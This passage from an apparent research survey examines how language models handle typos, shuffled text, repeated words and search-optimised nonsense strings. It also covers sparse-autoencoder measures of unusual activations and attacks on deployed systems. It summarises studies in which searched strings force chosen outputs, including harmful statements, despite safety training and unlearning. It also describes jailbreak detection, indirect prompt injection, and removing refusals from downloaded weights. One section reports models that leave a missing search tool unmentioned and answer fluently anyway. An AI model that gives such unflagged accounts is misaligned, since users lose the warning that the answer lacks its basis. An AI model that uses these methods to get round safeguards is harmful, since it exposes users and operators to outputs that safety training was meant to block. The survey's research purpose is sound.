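One likely reason is memorisation. MMLU is widely available online, so a model may recognise a question and recall the answer. Two typos could be enough to prevent this, and adding another 28 would then have no further effect on recall. Suresh and colleagues point out that accuracy also fell on MMLU-CF, so memorisation cannot explain the whole drop. But it may explain a lot of it, since Llama lost 15.7 points on MMLU with typos in 5 per cent of words, and only 7.4 points on MMLU-CF with typos in 75 per cent.

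Tokenisation is another reason. A common word usually has its own token, and a single wrong letter breaks it into fragments, so a second wrong letter in the same word does little extra harm. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced random characters in Wikipedia text and measured GPT-2's average loss per token, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The middle column below shows the chance that a five-letter word contains at least one wrong letter.

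| Characters replaced | Five-letter words with an error | GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.92 |
| 5% | 23% | 6.10 |
| 30% | 83% | 7.21 |
| 50% | 97% | 6.73 |

The loss rises faster than the share of broken words, probably because each broken word becomes several hard-to-predict fragments and makes the words after it harder to predict.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether typos hurt performance by breaking words into fragments or only by making the text longer. Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding fillers such as "um", which lengthened the problems without breaking any words, barely changed the score (84.0 per cent). The score fell to 70.6 per cent with a wrong key in 10 per cent of words, and to 56.9 per cent with swapped letters.

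Broken words don't always reduce accuracy, though. In a small test on Llama 3.3 70B, character confusions typical of scanned documents broke more words than typos did, yet accuracy stayed close to normal. The researchers' explanation is that scanning errors produce fragments the model has often seen, while swapped letters produce rare ones. Glitch tokens also cause trouble because the model has rarely seen them.

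The fragments also receive a disproportionate share of attention, but this does not seem to distract the model. Zhu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with typos, but substituted the attention scores from the undamaged problems, the embeddings, or both. The typos had lowered accuracy by 34 points. Restoring the embeddings recovered 56 per cent of this loss and restoring both recovered 71 per cent, but restoring only the attention scores lowered accuracy further. In another test, reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points. The model therefore seems to need the fragments to work out the intended word, though it does so unreliably.

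A model can correct a typo only if the rest of the text shows what the user meant. When the swapped characters were in a numeral in a maths problem, models that had previously solved the problem failed 77 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent otherwise. If "48" becomes "84", no reader could recover the original, and a model that calculates with 84 is following what the user typed. Part of the loss on maths problems therefore comes from missing information rather than misreading. In problems with irrelevant sentences added, typos in the relevant text lowered scores by 21 points, compared with only 2.5 points for typos in the irrelevant sentences.

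### Newer and larger models

Models from 2026 still have this weakness. Zhu and colleagues averaged accuracy over four tests with typos in 10 per cent of words:

| Model | No typos | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

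They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence is borderline. They gave GPT-5.4 only 100 questions per test, 400 in total, and the gap between the two modes was about 6 points. The size of the losses is also uncertain. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points to wrong keys and 28 to swapped letters in the main experiment, but only 5 and 1 in a control experiment with the same typo rate.

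It is unclear how much a model's size helps it handle typos. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typos in 20 per cent of characters changed 16 per cent of the answers of a model with 0.8 billion weights, 8 per cent for a related model with 4 billion, and 6 per cent for one with 9 billion. The smallest model changed at most 3 per cent of its answers on medical triage cases, where several clues pointed to the same conclusion. But *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between size and robustness, and some small models scored slightly higher with typos than without them.

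A model can perform well on clean text without being robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared how well 41 open models recognise what a user wants. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5 7B's.

Correcting the text before the model processes it can introduce new errors. Zhu and colleagues found that a spell-checker helped with wrong-key typos but did harm with swapped letters, because it sometimes replaced the misspelling with a different real word. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to repair the text itself, its accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage fell from 73 to 13 per cent, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. Mistaken repairs are also harder to notice than garbled words, because the repaired text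 is fluent.

### Shuffled text

Shuffling changes only the order of the tokens. Chan and colleagues shuffled a stretch containing 5 per cent of a text's tokens and found that GPT-2's loss rose from 3.92 to 4.37, compared with 5.91 when they mistyped 5 per cent of its characters. This comparison understates the relative harm of shuffling, because changing 5 per cent of the characters damages many more than 5 per cent of the words. At 50 per cent, shuffling and typos led to almost the same loss. In the comparison of 41 models, swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by only 2.2 points on average, and requests such as "play some jazz" are easy to recognise in any order.

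Shuffling has a larger effect on activations. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, measured it with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary directions they call *concepts*. For the language model Pythia 160M, they trained one autoencoder per layer on ordinary text, then counted how many concepts were active on average when they cut text into chunks and shuffled the chunks:

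| Layer (of 12) | Normal text | 30-word chunks | 6-word chunks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

The count barely changed in the first three layers, which mostly reflect individual words, but more than doubled by layer 9. The researchers describe this as a peak in the middle layers, though it comes fairly late in this model. The largest relative increase was at layer 11 (from 31.6 to 85.7).

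They also shuffled square patches of photographs for a vision model called CLIP. The count peaked at layer 6, where shuffling added 38 concepts, only 4 per cent more than the 966 that natural images activated. Each activation contains only 768 numbers, fewer than the 966 concepts used to describe it, so these autoencoders did not represent the activations very compactly.

Typos have a similar effect. Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories that should contain no typos. The model processes text one character at a time, so a typo cannot change how a word is split into tokens. When every word had a typo, layer 6 used nearly 30 per cent more concepts than on clean stories. The increase was almost proportional to the number of typos, without the steep initial change seen in the exam scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, which was certainly trained on text with typos,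 the increase on MMLU-CF reached about 10 per cent.

### Concepts found in pure noise

The most extreme experiment in *From Noise to Narrative* used only images. The researchers fed CLIP 1.3 million images of random static and trained autoencoders only on the resulting activations. To find out what the concepts the autoencoders learned meant, they ran 50,000 photographs through the model and collected the 16 that activated each concept most strongly. They counted a concept as meaningful if the labels of those 16 photographs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

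Many of the concepts passed this test. In the later layers, some responded to sharks, elephants or cats' faces. Some could also steer the model. In the strictest test, adding a concept's direction to the activations had to change the model's label to that concept for all 32 unrelated photographs.

The experiment shows only that activations from noise vary along some of the same directions that the model uses for real objects, such as sharks, not that the model detects those objects in noise. This fits the funnelling hypothesis, in which trained layers push unusual activations towards familiar regions. However, the individual concepts were not very stable. Two sets of autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared 35 per cent of their concepts in the first three layers, 14 per cent in layers 5 and 6, and 25 per cent in the deeper layers.

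### Predicting unfaithful summaries

Extra concepts would matter more if they led a model to make things up. To look for such a link in text, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (full of unsupported material). The researchers then tried to predict this score from the concepts active while Gemma read the article, before it started writing.

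On articles not used to fit the prediction, the concepts at layer 11 explained 27 per cent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.271). They also predicted whether a score was above or below the median with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This is a real signal, but it does not show that damaged input leads to invented output. The articles were ordinary text, and the prediction used which concepts were active, not how many. The prediction may work because the concepts reveal an article's subject and some subjects are harder to summarise.

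The researchers also suppressed the ten concepts most important to the prediction. Among the 252 least faithful summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 (lower is better). The scores would probably have improved somewhat after almost any intervention, because the researchers had selected these summaries for their bad scores. Suppressing ten random concepts on the same articles would show how much of the improvement is due to this selection.

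### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combined two signs of an unusual activation into one number, the *energy score*:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error, where x is the activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and s is the median error on the autoencoder's training data. The second term measures how surprising the active concepts are. Concept i has strength z_i and is active on a fraction p_i of the training examples. A concept that is active half the time adds nothing, and rarer concepts add more.

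Suppose a clean word has the median reconstruction error and activates one common concept, with p = 0.2 and strength 5. The first term is 1 and the second is 5 × log 4 = 6.9, so the score is 7.9. With a typo, the error grows by half, the common concept weakens to 4, and a rare concept with p = 0.001 appears at strength 1. The score is now 1.5 + 5.5 + 6.9, or about 14. The rare concept contributes half of it, though much weaker than the common one.

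In the small GPT-2 model, the average score rose from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos. Shakespeare's writing scored 600.4, so the score measures unfamiliarity in general and can't be used to distinguish damaged text from an unfamiliar style.

The researchers tested how well the energy score and the Gaussian distance measure could tell clean stories from damaged ones. With typos in 20 per cent of words, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.82 and the Gaussian measure 0.76. The two were almost uncorrelated at that level of damage, which is another case of different measures ranking different inputs as strange.

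The score also helped choose training data. The researchers sorted damaged stories into ten groups by energy score and fine-tuned the small model on one group at a time. Training on stories above the 70th percentile gave a final loss over 3 per cent lower than training on the lowest-scoring group. Training on the highest-scoring group also matched the lowest group's final loss in two-thirds as many steps. The gains were minimal for Llama 3.1 8B, probably because it had already learned from many typos.

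The same paper applies concept counts to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Of 9,938 such prompts, 4,571 worked on Llama 3.1 8B, and these activated more concepts at the last token of the prompt than those that failed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that successful jailbreaks are further out-of-distribution. However, they compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, not with ordinary requests. The last token's activation also helps determine how the reply begins, so some of the extra concepts may reflect the model preparing to write a long answer instead of a short refusal. A detector that used only the number of extra concepts was right about 68 per cent of the time.

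### Confusion in the model or a poor fit

An autoencoder is a separate network, so a higher concept count might reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Suppose the autoencoder's dictionary has two perpendicular directions, and natural activations always lie along one or the other. The activation (1, 0) needs one concept. If a typo moves it to (0.9, 0.3), it needs two. But if the activation is still on its plateau, the later layers may respond almost as they did before. The extra concept would then describe the displacement accurately but would not show that the model is confused.

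*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder's training doesn't ensure that its concepts behave well on unfamiliar activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a concept that responded to "living room" in English but not at all to the French translation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that good concepts for recognising answerable questions existed, but the standard search missed them. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), an autoencoder trained on broad data also uses most of its limited dictionary for common patterns, so it may have to represent rare ones by combining several concepts that fit poorly. However, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a large autoencoder's concepts were fairly robust across different kinds of text. Those texts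 were presumably all readable, so this was a milder test than shuffling every word.

Reconstruction error in the small GPT-2 model rose with the number of typos, which is direct evidence that fit gets worse. But *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that ordinary autoencoders sometimes reconstruct abnormal inputs very well, so a low error does not prove that an activation is natural.

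Concepts that look meaningful are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and often got interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with frozen random components come close to fully trained ones on standard measures. The noise experiment with CLIP therefore needs a comparison with random directions in the same layers, tested on the same photographs. The steering test is harder to dismiss because it requires a direction to change the model's output.

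The best argument that the model itself is confused is that accuracy falls as the count rises. But typos could cause both changes independently, and the two follow different curves. Fine-tuning provides somewhat better evidence. Suresh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its concepts on successful jailbreaks resemble those on unsuccessful ones, and the jailbreak success rate on new prompts fell from 46 to 7 per cent. Still, moving the activations towards those that precede a refusal might reduce jailbreaks even if the concepts are meaningless.

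They also used this method on passages with speech-recognition errors, matching the concepts to those from clean transcripts. Accuracy on questions about these passages rose from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent. Accuracy on clean passages also rose, from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting better at the task in general rather than from repairing the effects of the errors.

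A third possibility is that shuffled text really does contain more to represent. A normal sentence rules out most readings of each word, while a scrambled one leaves many open. A model that tracks those readings would need more concepts even if it were working properly. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training an autoencoder on both clean and damaged text. If the extra concepts disappeared, poor fit would explain them. If they remained, researchers could then remove them and check whether the model's answers improved.

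### A word repeated many times

Correctly spelled text can disrupt a model more than typos do. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word, could stop repeating it and output memorised training data instead. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) traced this kind of failure to the *attention sink*. This is a token, usually the first, that receives heavy attention from later positions regardless of its content.

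Llama 2 has to detect which token comes first. The heads in its first attention block tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself, so it receives a distinctive update. A few neurons in an early feedforward block respond to this update by adding a very large vector, which turns the position into an attention sink.

A long run of one word produces nearly the same attention update as a single token attending to itself. If every position holds the same token, every value is the same vector v, so the attention block's weighted average is v whatever the weights are. Instructions before the repeated word contribute other values, but their share shrinks as the run grows. If 990 repeats followed 10 tokens of instructions and all the weights were equal, the instructions would receive 1 per cent of the attention.

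The repeated words therefore activate the same neurons and become sinks themselves. This took about 450 repeats in the first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

The resulting text can be incoherent or fluent. After many repeats of "poem", the first Llama model moved on to "poetry" and "rhymes", then kept repeating "rhyming". In another run, it began a grammatical paragraph about the United States in the nineteenth century, then repeated the same few sentences. Pythia 12B, given "as" 50 times, wrote a coherent passage about 3D printing that closely resembles a web page in its training data. That passage looks like a default output, because a model that treats its position as the start of a text would make little use of what came before. But the other models needed far more than 50 repeats, so this example may have a different cause.

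The activations involved resemble the activation of a normal first token but occur at the wrong position. A detector that measures each activation's distance from all natural activations could therefore miss them.

When Yona and colleagues held the responsible neuron at its normal value, the repeated words no longer became sinks, and scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. The explanation is incomplete. Some words, including "dust", never became sinks in Llama 2 no matter how often they were repeated, and the behaviour of the first attention block was specific to that model. The researchers also do not know how the sinks lead to memorised text.

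In Llama 2, different heads handle different groups of tokens, and two different tokens from the same group can interfere in the same way as a repeated token does. For example, the string "Sch Com" gave both of its tokens abnormally large activations, and a filter for repeated words would not catch it.

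## Nonsense strings found by automated search

A program can repeatedly change the tokens of an arbitrary string, keeping the changes that make a chosen output more probable. Typing errors, shuffling and random tokens, by contrast, are introduced without checking how the model will react. The string the program finds may look as meaningless as random tokens, but the program has selected it for its effect on the model.

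Testing random strings shows how often nonsense produces a given output, while searching can show that at least one string produces it. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. If one in 10^60 of them made the model write a particular sentence, about 10^30 such strings would exist, but nobody would find one by typing at random. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that with almost any setting of a transformer's weights, any given output can be produced by some sequence of input embedding vectors. The theorem does not cover strings of tokens, so researchers have to run the search and count how often it succeeds.

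### Strings that produce a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran such a search for 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful statements. They used 20-token strings and four chat models, two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama 2. The models generated the most probable token at each step, and a string counted as a success if the reply contained the target word for word.

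| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Short targets were much easier. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91 per cent of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71 per cent on Llama 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20 and 10 per cent respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly influences the first few words, after which the model relies more on what it has already written. Lengthening the string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

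The target also has to be something the model might plausibly write. When the targets were random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. This is unsurprising, because a model that always picks the most probable token gives only one output per string, so 10^90 strings produce at most 10^90 outputs. There are about as many random targets of 20 tokens. If most strings produce ordinary sentences, the remaining strings can produce only a small fraction of those targets.

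The harmful targets were the easiest to reach, even though developers had trained these models to avoid harmful text. This doesn't show that the models tended to write such text, because the harmful statements and the Wikipedia sentences were also the most predictable targets on average, and predictable targets seem easier to reach. Still, the safety training gave no visible protection against these strings. Training a model to forget a subject gave only partial protection. A version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books still produced 36 per cent of 60 target sentences about them, compared with 66 per cent for the original model.

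Even when a string failed to produce its target text, the model's reply was usually readable. In one case, the target was a sentence about a Russian pop group's second album, and Vicuna described an album by a different Russian band. In another, Llama 2 called the string a cryptic message and offered an interpretation. Strings of random tokens typically got something close to a default reply, saying that the question made no sense.

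### How the strings differ from random tokens

Llama 2 7B assigned the searched strings about the same perplexity as random tokens (11.7 and 11.6 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 4.1 for natural prompts). But the searched strings have some structure. Those aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", although the targets never did. On average, about 2 of a string's 20 tokens also appeared in its target, but strings with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful.

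Cherepanova and Zou also plotted the last prompt token's final-layer activations in two dimensions, and successful strings, random strings and natural prompts formed separate clusters. This separation is weaker evidence of a special kind of processing than it may seem. The last activation determines how the reply begins, so random strings would cluster together because the model responds to them with similar complaints. The natural prompts all asked the model to repeat a given sentence, and that shared wording could have produced their cluster.

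The successful strings were fragile. Deleting a single token made most of them fail. The paper's summary gives a success rate below 20 per cent after the deletion, but its detailed results give only a failure rate above 70 per cent. Changing two or more tokens disabled over 90 per cent. For Llama 2, removing the punctuation disabled 97 per cent, so the punctuation was not just a by-product of the search.

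A later study gives better evidence about the activations because it compares prompts with nearly the same effect. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for unreadable equivalents of ordinary prompts on 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, including versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. A simple classifier could use a few entries of the last token's activation to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The unreadable prompts used rarer tokens, which the model may have learned less well, as with glitch tokens.

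They also converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities. In the models fine-tuned for chat, the probabilities for each pair of prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The final agreement is expected, because the researchers kept only pairs with similar outputs, but it comes surprisingly late. The model reaches nearly the same prediction from activations that look quite different through most of the layers.

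### Results on newer and larger models

Strings found by searching with one model often work on others. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used Vicuna to find unreadable versions of 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request to name two ways to aerate soil. They gave these strings to other models and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the original instruction. The reply got the top rating for 75 of the 100 strings with Gemini Pro, 62 with GPT-4, 54 with Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 with Claude 3 Haiku.

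This transfer is less mysterious than it sounds, because the search started from a readable guess at the instruction and many of the results still contain recognisable words. The unreadable version of the soil request, for instance, includes "aerate soil". The rest of each string also matters. In 92 per cent of cases on Vicuna, the unreadable prompts reproduced the original's range of outputs better than GPT-4's readable reconstructions did, so they captured something that the paraphrases missed.

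The newest models in these studies are Qwen3.5 27B and OLMo 3 7B. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had another language model write system prompts (instructions placed before the user's question) and kept the ones that worked best. These prompts were mostly meaningless characters, with just enough English to fix the format of the answer. Qwen3.5 27B correctly answered 55.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions with the best gibberish, 54.4 per cent with readable prompts on irrelevant subjects, and 41.1 per cent with the best of seven standard prompts.

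The researchers conclude that a prompt's structure can change a model's behaviour even when the prompt has no meaning. However, the science questions were readable, so the model may have ignored the gibberish and followed the format instruction. Running the same questions with only the format instruction would show whether the gibberish had any effect.

A model that ignored the prompt was less likely to meet their second goal, which was to make it choose option A whatever the question. Gibberish achieved this 56.7 per cent of the time on Qwen3.5 27B, compared with 99.7 per cent for readable but irrelevant prompts and 92.2 per cent for a direct order. A model with no preference among four options would choose A about 25 per cent of the time, so the gibberish had a real but limited effect. The search tried far fewer candidates than a token-by-token search would, which may partly explain why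 the gibberish did worse. None of these tests measures how often a search could make a newer model produce an exact sentence, so they do not update the success rates from 2024.

### Unreadable text that models can still use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether a model can get information out of such strings. They searched for unreadable rewritings of short passages that Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B could translate back into the original. They then put each rewriting before a normal question about the passage. One set of 100 passages contained invented facts, such as a made-up company's packaging scheme, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 easy arithmetic problems.

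The control was a version of each passage with its words shuffled and symbols inserted, which was also the starting point of the search. The average accuracy of five models that had no role in the search was:

| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Searched rewriting | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled, with inserted symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

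GPT-4o, one of the five models, scored 0.88 on the facts and 0.53 on the arithmetic with the rewritings found by search. Base models, which haven't been trained as chatbots, could also solve some of the arithmetic problems, so the ability doesn't depend entirely on training with users' messy instructions.

Models can also learn from unreadable text. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 instructions with good answers and replaced the instructions with unreadable rewritings found by automated search, leaving the answers in normal English. They fine-tuned three base models on this data, and a judge compared the models' replies with those of models trained on the readable instructions. The models trained on the rewritings won 49.7 per cent of the time on average, which is practically a tie.

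Much of this success comes from the answers, because a model learns from them how to reply whatever text comes before. On a second benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 0.760 after training with readable instructions and 0.748 after training with the rewritings. It still scored 0.627 after training with random tokens in place of the instructions, and 0.631 after training with no instructions. The gap between the rewritings and the random tokens is decent evidence that the rewritings carry usable information. Gemma 2 9B benefited less, scoring 0.605 with the rewritings and 0.582 with no instructions.

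In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on rewritten arithmetic problems and tested them on other rewritten problems. Accuracy averaged 31.8 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent after training on readable problems. The rewritings must therefore share some patterns that a model can learn.

### Understanding or picking out keywords

Models may be picking out the recognisable words in these strings and inferring how they probably fit together, which is a simpler explanation than Duan and colleagues' view that models understand the strings. The rewritings contain many words from the original passages, and when the researchers excluded those words from the search, the results were much worse. Removing an original word also tended to change the model's final activation more than removing one of the other tokens.

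The questions on invented facts are a poor test of this explanation. If a question asks which company launched a scheme, and the string contains only one company name, a model can answer without working out anything else. The scoring also checked only for the expected keywords. Arithmetic is a better test because the model has to know which number belongs to which object. One problem describes 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The total is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49, but a model that mixes up the numbers might calculate 7 × 14 + 5 = 103.

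On the arithmetic problems, models scored twice as high on the rewritings found by search as on the shuffled versions, which contain all the original words, so keywords alone can't explain the result. The search must have found helpful arrangements of the words, or helpful tokens to put around them. But models still lost more than a third of their natural-text accuracy on the rewritings, so what they recover is often incomplete.

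The paper also makes an unfair comparison that seems to count even more strongly against the keyword explanation. The researchers kept only the most influential 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the tokens in each natural problem. Even with 70 per cent, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.25 on four models, while the searched rewritings scored between 0.41 and 0.75. But in the published example, all three shortened versions of the starfish problem omit the number 14, so even someone who understood the remaining words perfectly couldn't solve it.

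The paper also reports that a rewriting's activations became more similar to the original's once the model had processed the question. The researchers interpret this as the model working out the right order of the keywords. But the same question followed both versions, so the activations would probably have become more similar even if the model had ignored the passage.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed strings found by automated search token by token. Their main experiment used 208 strings of 10 tokens that each made Pythia 6.9B write a particular continuation. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. Most of the deleted tokens were probably there only because the search used a fixed length.

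The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, as "they" does with "attack". The remaining tokens ranged from fillers, which the researchers could replace with many unrelated tokens, to keywords, which they could replace with only a few tokens of similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

Some substitutions changed the output in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. This tendency was modest, but it is hard to explain if the model treats the whole string as a single arbitrary code.

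The strings' effect depended on token order, which suggests that they don't work through keywords alone. After the researchers shuffled the tokens, the overlap between the new continuation and the old one averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. This may be partly because shuffling separates adjacent tokens that often form a single word. In the earlier tests on Vicuna and other models, Melamed and colleagues likewise found that replacing random tokens harmed unreadable prompts more than natural ones, so the odd-looking tokens contribute to the prompts' effect.

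Natural prompts behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61 per cent of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia passages without changing the model's continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Shuffling the remaining tokens was as destructive as shuffling the searched strings. The keyword explanation is partly right, but it leaves out local word order and the special role of the last token. The models understand the strings to some extent, if "understanding" means using these cues as they do with normal text. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they reliably reconstruct the full meaning.

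### Activations that random text does not reach

A search can also target a model's activations instead of its output. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia 12B and searched for 12-token prompts that push the activation as far as possible along each direction. They compared the best prompt from the search with the best of 1,024 random prompts and the best match in 100 million tokens of real text.

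They measured distance in standard deviations of the random prompts' scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,024 random prompts should be a little over 3 standard deviations above the average. The searched prompts scored much further from the average than either the random prompts or the real text. As an illustration, the researchers note that reaching 7.5 standard deviations would take at least a trillion random prompts.

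The advantage disappeared for searched prompts about as fluent as real text, which did slightly worse than real text. Reaching the extreme values along these random directions therefore required abnormal text, not just a clever choice among normal sentences.

The search gave a different result for one of the model's pattern detectors, a number in the tenth layer that grows large for phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". It found prompts that string several of these phrases together, as well as misspellings that also trigger the detector. Even the fairly fluent prompts it found produced values 1 to 1.5 units higher than real text of similar perplexity. Writers rarely use three such phrases in a row, so a survey of real text would not show how strongly the detector can respond.

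### Why plateaus do not prevent this

Activation plateaus are compatible with these results because a random direction is extremely unlikely to match one that the model uses. This would explain why random rotations barely changed GPT-2's predictions, yet a search can find 20 tokens that determine a whole sentence of output. In Pythia 12B's activation space, which has 5,120 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a given direction is less than one in 10^300. Even if the model used a million directions, a test of a million random ones would almost certainly miss them all. A search can succeed where random tests fail because it keeps whatever changes bring the output closer to the target.

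A searched string also changes the activations at every position, whereas most plateau experiments disturbed only one. A plateau around one prompt's activation does not limit what a completely different prompt can do.

Plateaus might make the search easier, because the string only has to reach some point on the right plateau. This would fit the finding that unreadable prompts and their natural equivalents differ in the middle layers but agree at the end. In the same experiments, Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive entries of the activations to zero, and at most layers this changed the predictions about equally for unreadable and natural prompts. Unreadable prompts are fragile to token edits, but they do not seem unusually fragile to changes in their activations. Replacing a token is a large change, so it can move the activations off a plateau when a smaller change would not.

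The searched strings therefore cause neither collapse nor a default output, much as adversarially altered images did not move classifiers towards their constant answer. Duan and colleagues' rewritings come close to producing corrections, because a successful answer matches the answer to the original passage. The strings found by Cherepanova and Zou have no natural original for the model to recover. Different strings produce different sentences, and changing one token usually stops the model from producing the target sentence. These outputs are informative responses, but the information comes from the person who ran the search, who chose the target sentence in advance.

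## What this means for deployed systems under attack

Many of the experiments so far needed white-box access (control over the model's internals), which most attackers lack. Someone who uses a model through a company's website has only black-box access, though they can often send images or sound as well as text.

An attacker of a deployed system can send messages and adapt them after reading the replies, but cannot see the weights, change the operator's instructions or edit earlier messages. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied an attacker with roughly this access in *Jailbroken*.

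Images give attackers somewhat more freedom than text does. Many models turn patches of an image into vectors and process them alongside the token embeddings, and these vectors need not match any token's embedding. An attacker can also change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, whereas the smallest possible change to a text is a different token. But the attacker can only reach vectors that the image-processing part of the model produces from some picture.

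Many deployed systems read web pages, emails and documents on a user's behalf. An attacker can plant instructions in these sources, hoping the model will follow them, without ever contacting the model directly. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the company that runs the service.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also insert vectors, fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and run it without any of the developer's filters. Finlayson and colleagues pushed activations into the region that leads to refusals, and someone with the weights could try pushing them out of it. The defences below therefore protect hosted models much better than downloaded ones.

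### When fluent output hides a failure

A model that writes coherently after odd input is more useful than one that breaks down. Customers mistype, paste in half a table or switch languages mid-sentence, and they still want an answer.

When a model gives a fluent wrong answer, the operator gets no warning. A program that crashes leaves an error in a log, so engineers can count the crashes and rerun the failed jobs, but a fluent wrong answer goes straight to the customer or into the next step of an automated process.

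The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, includes a simple test of this. Researchers gave models tasks that normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem unmentioned ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An answer written without the search results resembles a default output because it reads well but lacks the information the user expected it to be based on.

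Models also rarely decline to answer when they are wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, and analysed 5,552 wrong answers. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4 per cent of them. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 per cent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so these figures don't show whether the doubt is a useful warning.

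In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. In the first case, the model replaced an odd input with the nearest familiar one, which helps when the oddity is a typo but does harm when the user changed the detail on purpose.

### Requests that safety training did not cover

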